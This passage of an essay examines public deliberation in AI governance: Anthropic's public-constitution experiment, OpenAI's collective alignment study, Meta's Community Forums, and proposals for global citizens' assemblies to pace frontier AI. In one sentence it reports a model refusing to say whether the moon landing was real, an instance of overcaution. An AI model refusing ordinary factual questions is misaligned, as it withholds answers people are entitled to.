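- They kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because the standard constitution contained 95. The cut-off worked out at 0.723, or about 85% support in both groups.
- They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

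A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 70% in the smaller one would have scored about 0.67 and fallen below the cutoff, even though 86% of all participants agreed with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to majority rule. Multiplying the groups' levels of support makes that less true, at least for a minority that Polis identifies as a group. But it also makes some demands for justice harder to pass. One opening statement was that AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and either group could have blocked it, however much those communities wanted it.

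About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the standard one. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same:

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
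|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 points | 8 points |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 points | 22 points |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. This lead was only just statistically significant. The reduction in bias was relatively large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on it. The models also differed on some questions, such as whether the moon landing was faked. The public model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

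Because the constitutions were the only planned difference, they probably caused most of these effects. The public seems to have noticed something Anthropic's staff missed, since the staff could have written a principle about disability themselves but had not. It is less clear whether the model followed the public's list as a whole. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a specific principle. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, although those conflicts are what people most need to deliberate about.

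The experiment had one known effect on a commercial product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants from Claude. Public input does not appear to have entered this constitution directly. Anthropic reported seeking feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude, but mentioned no public process. Willison (2026) counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. An idea from 2023 may have influenced the authors, but nobody has traced one.

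Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though not through minipublics. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company also collected the hopes and fears of nearly 81,000 Claude users, and Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that its researchers' findings lead to changes in the model. But these users chose to take part, and they would not include a claims handler who lost her job to Claude but never used it.

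Joe Carlsmith, a lead author of the new constitution, gives a different argument for public influence in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026). Speaking only for himself, he says that publishing such a document lets people see what a company intends, respond and hold it to account. Publication does let people tell a deliberate policy from a mistake, but it does not oblige Anthropic to answer anyone who dislikes the policy.

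### OpenAI's grants and collective alignment

OpenAI began in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. The recipients included vTaiwan's organisers and the researchers who developed generative social choice. The programme produced useful work on methods, but none of it is known to have changed an OpenAI model. The company formed a team to continue the work, which it calls collective alignment.

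In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. This gave the public a specific text to influence. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and around a third of whom lived in the United States. The participants did not read the Model Spec. Each saw between five and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, so that researchers could see where its rankings differed from the participants'.

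The participants agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec, because the model doing the ranking had learned from data on human preferences. Its rankings might have matched people's fairly often whatever the Model Spec said.

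Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It distinguished changes that clarified what the Model Spec already meant from changes of principle. It also warned that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the document's order of authority, especially those that apply across its whole platform.

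The proposals that OpenAI held back concerned erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. It had serious reasons, since someone who judges a single political message cannot see that the same rule might let a campaign send a million different ones, and the participants had not considered children's safety when they judged erotica. But they missed these risks because the study never asked about them. A citizens' jury could have heard from an expert on propaganda and a child psychologist before deciding. OpenAI acknowledges that people need more time and context to deliberate, and that it did not check its final proposals with the participants.

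OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it was still investing in public feedback. That October, it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. No public evidence shows that participants in collective alignment, or any new sample of the public, influenced that revision.

### Meta's Community Forums

Meta has come closer to deliberation in the usual sense. It works with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by James Fishkin, to hold Deliberative Polls that Meta calls Community Forums. Participants meet online in small video groups moderated by software.

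Participants in the October 2023 forum considered what principles should guide AI chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend deliberating on 38 proposals. Meta chose the countries, all of which have many Meta users. A control group of 1,108 people completed the same surveys without deliberating.

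The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain, from 50% to 54% in the United States, and by four to five points in Brazil and Germany. But the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. These figures are not adjusted for any change in the control group. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, so participants may have been unusually interested in the subject.

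Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* credits participants with influencing several product decisions. They wanted to know what data a chatbot was using, and this guided features such as notifications. They accepted a chatbot using past conversations if users knew about it, and this informed Meta's approach to memory. The forum also helped a design team choose a more neutral default personality.

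A second forum on AI, in October 2024, involved 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. They supported agents that remember earlier conversations, and preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standardised ones. They also favoured human-like agents that respond to emotional cues, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. After this forum Meta promised to disclose more about what it did with the results, and the lab promised to call participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them. In March 2026 Meta updated its page on the 2024 forum, listing the findings but naming no product that had changed.

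The format then spread to other companies. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a flight, in a forum involving Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were comfortable with agents doing low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones, though less so if a person had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them from someone's location or language. The lab planned another forum with more companies for 2026. In July it held an invitation-only symposium on what makes people adopt AI, a question of commercial interest to companies selling it.

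### What changed

The changes that companies have linked to these exercises are fairly small:

| Exercise | Participants | Change linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, virtual worlds, 2022 | More than 6,300 in 32 countries | A speech-detection tool called mute assist |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 in the United States | A principle on disability rights |
| Meta, chatbots, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Notifications, approach to memory, neutral default |
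| Meta, AI agents, 2024 | 887 in five countries | None named |
| OpenAI, collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Some revisions to the Model Spec |
| Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 in two countries | None named |

All of this evidence comes from the companies, which have good reason to tell participants that their time was well spent. The disability principle is the most convincing case, because researchers can compare the public's constitution with the company's and see that only the public's contained it. Memory is the least convincing case, because a chatbot that remembers its users is more useful and harder to leave, and Meta would very probably have built one anyway. The participants may have affected the notifications that came with it.

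Events in 2025 also cast doubt on how much the forums influenced Meta's rules. Participants in 2023 had discussed romantic relationships with chatbots, and Meta says they stressed the needs of vulnerable users. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. The forum had apparently not led Meta to remove these passages in almost two years, but Meta removed them within days of Reuters asking about them.

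### What the companies did not ask

The companies opened a particular kind of decision to the public:

- Tone, such as how human or how friendly a chatbot should seem.
- Defaults, such as whether it remembers earlier conversations.
- Contested answers, such as how it discusses politics or conspiracy theories.
- Safeguards for users, such as whether an agent needs approval before it spends their money.

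Participants in these six exercises were not asked whether a company should train a more powerful model, when it should release one, who should own it or who should receive the profits. They were also not asked about the people whose work the models would replace. The laboratory in Denise's case could have run all six exercises without hearing that its next product would end her career.

The method partly explains this omission. A constitution or a Model Spec describes what a model does once it exists. If a participant in the Anthropic experiment had written "Do not sell this to insurers until they have a plan for their staff", nobody could have turned it into an instruction for choosing between two replies, and the researchers would have had good technical grounds to remove it as irrelevant. A company that wants advice on its own conduct has to ask a different question and send the answer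 to its board instead of its training team.

Meanwhile, the other decisions are going ahead without the public. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes a voluntary safety accord that the heads of the leading laboratories signed at the White House in September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint body to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reports. They modelled it on the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers, except that no government agency would supervise it. Austin cites a poll in which 63% of Americans wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The companies already know how to commission a Deliberative Poll, which could show whether Americans would still want a pause after hearing about its possible drawbacks.

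### Limited input and its critics

The organisers' best argument is that limited input is better than none. Alice Siu, who helps run Meta's forums at Stanford, argues that a varied group of people raises questions that staff working in isolation miss (Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*). The disability principle supports this. Meta adds that it asks about general principles rather than particular products so that the answers can guide many later decisions. This is sensible in a fast-moving industry, but it makes the public's influence harder to check, because almost any product can be said to respect a principle such as transparency.

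These exercises have also set precedents. Anthropic and OpenAI released data from their studies, so critics can repeat the analysis, and six companies have shown that competitors can share one forum. Future exercises might cover more sensitive subjects. Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents representing members of the public could deliberate on choices that depend on information a company cannot publish, though people would then have to trust the company that ran the agents.

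Claudia Chwalisz considers the AI companies' experiments useful building blocks, but says they fall short of the standard of an ordinary citizens' assembly. In a speech summarised by DemocracyNext, she criticised online-only formats, narrow samples, the exclusion of people who know little about AI and the lack of clear results. The criticism about exclusion applies to Anthropic's experiment, but is less fair to Meta's forums, which included people who had never used a chatbot. These participants were generally more cautious than chatbot users, so excluding them would have changed the results.

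Company statements give some support to the suspicion of participation washing. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the industry-wide forum "underscore[d] the importance of our key focus areas". When a convenor hears only confirmation, either it anticipated the public's views very well or it asked questions that could not produce embarrassing answers. But the charge is too strong for the companies as a group, because Anthropic trained and tested a model on the public's principles and OpenAI published disagreements it had not resolved. The exercises are better described as unusually good product research. It is misleading for a company to present them as the public governing AI, and Siu herself writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough".

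### How a company could bind itself

The least demanding commitment would be for a company to promise publicly to answer every recommendation, with reasons, by a fixed date. Meta's updates describe findings it has used, but participants also need to know which ones it set aside. For accepted recommendations, an outside evaluator could test whether the model behaves as the company promised, which would fill the gap that *C3AI* identified.

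A company can also give up some of its discretion, as Meta did in 2020 when it launched its Oversight Board. The board is a group of experts rather than a minipublic, but its decisions on whether particular posts stay up bind Meta, and Meta must reply publicly to its advice on wider policy. A company could make a similar arrangement with a citizens' panel. It might promise to adopt any default on memory or advertising that 75% of the panel supports, unless an independent reviewer finds it unlawful or dangerous.

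Lafont's objection to binding minipublics is weaker here because she compares a group chosen by lot with an elected legislature, whereas the alternative to this panel is an unelected product team. The law would still have to override the panel's decisions, so that a company could not use them to avoid regulation.

Commitments about behaviour do not help if the company writes the question. An independent convenor, such as a university or a public agency with its own funding, could choose the remit, the witnesses and the sample. Landemore wants an assembly independent of both laboratories and national governments. But an outside convenor may find that nobody has to respond to it, as the organisers of the American telecommunications panel discovered. The convenor also needs the company's test results and release plans, which the company can refuse to hand over.

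Competition is another obstacle, as it was for Denise's employer, but legislation could impose the same duties on every large laboratory. For instance, it could require each laboratory, before releasing a major model, to tell an independent panel which occupations the model is likely to affect. The panel would include workers from those occupations and could call the laboratory's staff as witnesses. The laboratory would still decide whether to release the model, but only after publishing a reply to the panel's recommendations.

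## Proposals for international assemblies on the pace of AI

A national law that makes laboratories answer a panel before they release a model binds only the laboratories in that country, and legislators may not pass it if they expect foreign laboratories to pull ahead. In 2026 several people therefore asked for international action on the pace of AI. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published in July by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Audrey Tang in a speech in Japan, transcribed on archive.tw, 2026). The letter leaves open who would decide when to use the tools. Dario Amodei's call in September left the pace mainly to the laboratories, with outside evaluators watching them. His November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,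 would let the US government block risky training and would make a laboratory wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Al Jazeera reported that later that month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Governments would have to negotiate that framework. Under all of these proposals, ordinary people would influence the pace mainly by voting in national elections, if their country holds them.

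### A witness for rival companies and states

Landemore and Tang responded to the September call by proposing a global citizens' assembly that would set the pace of frontier AI. Its members would represent the diversity of humanity, and it would be independent of the laboratories and national governments.

Their argument starts from two nested races, one among laboratories and one between the United States and China. American companies and officials cite the second race as their main objection to regulating the first, because they fear that China will win if American laboratories slow down. An international agreement would remove that objection.

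Landemore and Tang think this requires assurance, not a world authority with the power to force everyone to slow down. Assurance consists of verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have made a start on verification by promising to let independent evaluators see their systems much as employees do. But the laboratories engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds used, so a rival laboratory has little reason to rely on the result, and a rival government has even less. The assembly is meant to be a witness that these rivals would also believe.

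An assembly of a few hundred lay people could realistically approve the thresholds, help choose the inspectors, question them in public and declare whether each side had kept its commitments. This would be useful, but the assembly would know only what the inspectors could find out, because its members could not tell for themselves whether a data centre was training a forbidden model.

### The stag hunt

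Landemore and Tang compare the races between laboratories and between countries to a stag hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay in position. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only for fear that another is about to. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one laboratory or country can gain by racing alone.

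Suppose two countries each decide whether to pace AI development or race, with these payoffs:

| | If the other country paces | If the other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from pacing | 4 | 0 |
| Payoff from racing | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other country paces. Pacing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Pacing is better only if 4*p* is more than *p* + 2, that is, if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60% expects 2.4 from pacing and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though both countries would be better off pacing together. At 70% it expects 2.8 from pacing and 2.7 from racing, so it paces.

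In a case like this, a trusted witness could change the outcome by making each government slightly more confident in the other. The assembly's public reporting would help, because each government has to worry about what its rival believes as well as what it wants, and after a public report each would know that the other had heard the same news.

However, the argument depends on the 3 in the table, which is the value of racing against a pacer. If that value is 5 instead, racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing for every *p*. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if both had paced. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain its rival would pace would still gain by racing. Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma,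 since a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to value the lead more highly. In September he told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

An assembly could change what governments believe about each other, but it could not by itself change the payoffs. It might persuade a government that a lead is worth less than it thought, though scientists who study the risks are probably better placed to do that. Penalties would change the payoffs more directly. If other countries imposed a penalty of 2 on any country that raced against a pacer, the payoff for doing so would fall from 5 back to 3, and the game would be a stag hunt again.

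Verification can also change the payoffs if countries respond to what they learn. Suppose one country races secretly while the other paces, and inspectors have an 80% chance of catching it in time for the other to start racing too, which leaves both with 2. The secret racer then gets 5 a fifth of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.6. The other country averages 1.6 instead of 0. With these payoffs, pacing is the better choice if the other country has more than about a 22% chance of pacing.

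These numbers are invented, but they suggest that good inspection would do more than a trusted witness. The history of arms control suggests the same. The United States and the Soviet Union had no neutral witness for their nuclear treaties and relied on their own satellites and, from 1988, on inspecting each other's sites. AI may be harder to monitor, since satellites can show a data centre but not what its computers are doing. An assembly would be most useful if the inspectors were competent but one side doubted their honesty.

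### The Global Assembly and the Citizens' Track

The Global Assembly, which met in 2021 to discuss the climate crisis, shows that a global assembly is at least possible to organise. No list of the world's residents exists, so the organisers first chose 100 places on a map by lottery, weighted towards densely populated places. Organisations near each place approached people and found several candidates. A second lottery then picked one person for each place, so that the group resembled the world's population by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

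The 100 members came from about 50 countries and met online for 68 hours between October and December. They spoke dozens of languages. English was the common one, and many members followed through interpreters, often from the local organisations that had recruited them. In November, members presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow. Guterres had welcomed the project, but the assembly had no formal role in the negotiations and no known effect on them, and governments had never promised to respond to it.

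Supporters then tried to make the assembly permanent. Democracy Without Borders described plans to launch a standing version at a UN summit in September 2024. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wrote that the standing assembly was being set up with an initial focus on climate and the COP30 conference in Brazil. They wanted it to take up AI too, because public voices were scarce in the AI debate.

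A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, is trying to connect deliberation on AI to the United Nations. It has about 30 supporting organisations, and Connected by Data is its interim secretariat. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum in which governments and others discuss non-military AI. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Citizens' Track wants to make community assemblies and global deliberation central to such talks. It held events in Geneva that month and launched a white paper. On July 31 it published recommendations for the next dialogue, and in September it began workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold their own assemblies on AI.

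The campaign has an advantage over the 2021 assembly because the dialogue will meet again and organisers can prepare for it. But the dialogue is a place for discussion and has no power over laboratories. Even if diplomats regularly heard from citizens there, somebody else would have to turn the citizens' recommendations into rules.

### Five designs

Connected by Data set out five options for global deliberation on AI in 2024, which Davies, in *OpenGovHub discussion*, summarises. They differ in who organises the discussion and where the results go:

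| Design | How it works | Likely use in decisions about pace |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels meet before a summit or scientific report and send delegates | Comments on a draft that governments are about to discuss |
| Global assembly | An independent core group chosen by lot, with self-organised community assemblies around it | One joint judgment on acceptable risk |
| Distributed dialogue | Partners hold local discussions within a common framework, and a global report combines them | A record of where regions disagree, plus local influence |
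| Collective intelligence | Many people take part through digital platforms | Quick advice to companies and officials |
| Commissioning body | Experts with a budget pay existing assemblies to consider questions about AI | Advice on particular effects, such as AI's use of energy |

Landemore and Tang envision an assembly that acts as a witness to an agreement. Only the global assembly could do this, and it would have to be a standing body because it would need to report more than once. The deliberative review is less ambitious but easier to start. It could feed into the next UN dialogue, which is scheduled and has an audience.

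*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes a design between a single assembly and a network, with separate juries on safety, economic transition, rights and the global commons, and a further jury to resolve conflicts between them. This would save time, but the pace of AI affects all four subjects. If the safety jury wanted a two-year delay and the economic jury wanted cheaper medicine sooner, the jury resolving the conflict would have to make the main decision after hearing the least evidence.

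According to Democracy Without Borders, Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested replacing or supplementing the appointed members of OpenAI's board with an assembly drawn from all over the world. Unlike the designs above, this would give citizens power over a laboratory. The assembly could directly affect the pace of one company, but without an agreement among the others, slowing down might let a competitor take the lead.

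### State consent and closed societies

The two governments that matter most have not agreed to any of these proposals. Kornbluh (2026) reports in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, and that Trump said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. The American public is more worried. In the five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, although the pollsters worded the question differently. A future president might therefore find an assembly's advice convenient. But the record of climate assemblies suggests that their impact depends heavily on leaders who can act on their advice. South Korea's president could follow the public's answer on two reactors because his government controlled them, but no leader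 has that authority over the whole world.

Landemore replies that a global text on AI would not need legal force. In an essay from August 2026, she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have cited for decades. However, governments themselves adopted the declaration in 1948, and a citizens' text would start with much less authority unless the General Assembly adopted it too. She also suggests that states that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to preferential arrangements for chips and computing power. Restricting access to chips would put pressure on many countries, but little on the United States, whose companies design most of the best chips.

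The assembly has to be credible to both the Chinese and US governments, and this seems the weakest part of the proposal. An assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would have about 17 members from China, 18 from India and four from the United States. Chinese members might have good reason to avoid contradicting their government. A secret ballot would protect their votes, though not what they said in discussion, and the Chinese authorities could still prevent organisers from recruiting freely. The US government would then suspect the 17 Chinese members of following instructions, and would complain that the country with the most advanced laboratories had only four seats. Giving both countries extra seats would reduce the complaints but make the assembly less representative of humanity.

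Landemore's quickest plan would not solve this problem. She proposes starting with a consultation through the most popular AI services, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people. None is officially available in mainland China. Chinese companies could run a parallel consultation, as her appeal to technology leaders there implies, but their government would control what the questions could mention. Using the laboratories' products is also hard to reconcile with the September proposal for an assembly independent of laboratories. Landemore accepts that such a consultation would have limited legitimacy. She wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that companies do not end up owning a process they started.

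### Language, secrecy, cost and time

Money can largely solve the practical problem of translation. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* points to the European Citizens' Panels as evidence that people can deliberate across borders, and the EU provides professional interpreters for its official languages. A global assembly would need many more languages. If interpreters have to wait for each speaker to finish, 68 hours of meetings contain only about 34 hours of discussion. AI interpretation could save most of the lost time, but the organisers would have to check it carefully for languages with little written material. They would also have to check summaries. Landemore cites an analysis in which *The Economist* compared 25 AI models with a survey of values in 88 countries. It found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's and that the models tended to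 understate the world's moral diversity.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. To judge the pace of AI, members would need to know how fast it is moving inside the laboratories. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. But Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up development elsewhere. An assembly would have received the estimate without that evidence. The company's reason may well be sound, and no government would give security clearance to 100 members from 50 countries.

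Xiyue recommends that assemblies set limits beforehand and review conduct afterwards. This division of work is a partial answer. For example, members might require a pause whenever inspectors from three countries agree that a model can do most AI research by itself. The members would not need to see the model, but they would still have to trust the inspectors.

Cost is a weaker objection. The French climate convention cost about €5.4 million by the most widely reported figure, or €36,000 for each of its 150 members. At that rate, a global assembly of 1,000 people would cost €36 million, less than 0.02% of the amount invested in American AI companies in 2025. The source of the money matters more than the amount, because few people would regard an assembly as independent if the laboratories paid for it directly.

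Proponents have two replies to the objection that assemblies are too slow. The first is that the work can be done in stages. Landemore's consultation could produce a draft within months. Online groups with AI facilitators would then test and correct it, and national assemblies and referendums would lead up to a global assembly that could amend or replace the draft. In remarks published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang had earlier suggested running some stages in parallel, with online discussion setting the agenda for regional assemblies while these fed into a global one. The second reply is that some delay is desirable. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* describes deliberation as a way to slow things down just enough to reach legitimate and safe decisions.

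That second reply works only if development waits for the assembly. Amodei's November plan offers a possible opening, because a waiting period of 60 to 90 days is longer than the five weeks or so that citizens' juries have taken from first meeting to last. A standing panel with trained members and a prepared briefing could advise during the wait, but there would not be time to recruit members in 50 countries first.

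### What the poorest countries would gain

A lottery based on population would give poorer countries far more seats than they have on the boards of AI companies. Close to half of the members would come from countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income. In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Tang also proposed giving former members of citizens' assemblies a role in running a global process, with a balance between richer and poorer regions. That balance could matter as much as the distribution of seats, because the people who run an assembly influence which question it considers and which witnesses it hears.

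These members might not vote for a slowdown. Landemore expects people in Africa and India to emphasise development and control of data more than people in the West do. Someone whose village has no doctor may reasonably want a good medical model sooner, while a data worker may fear that the same model will end her job. The September proposal presents the assembly as a way to slow AI down, but the organisers could not promise a slowdown and still ask the members a fair question. If the members preferred a faster pace, the proposal's supporters would have to accept that answer or explain why it should not count.

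Members from poor countries would go home to places with few frontier chips, no frontier laboratory and little influence over either, whatever they recommended. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on sortition and deliberation at the expense of lasting democratic publics. This criticism is especially relevant to international assemblies. A union of data workers or an alliance of governments that buy AI services together can keep negotiating for years after an assembly has finished. The community assemblies that the Citizens' Track supports might help such groups form but would not replace them.

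The governments and companies that control AI would have to hand over part of that control to give poorer countries power as well as a hearing. They could let poorer countries run the most capable models on computers those countries own, or pay a share of profits into a fund that those countries manage. A global assembly could recommend both, but richer governments could decline to follow its recommendations, as they often have with resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where developing countries hold most of the votes.
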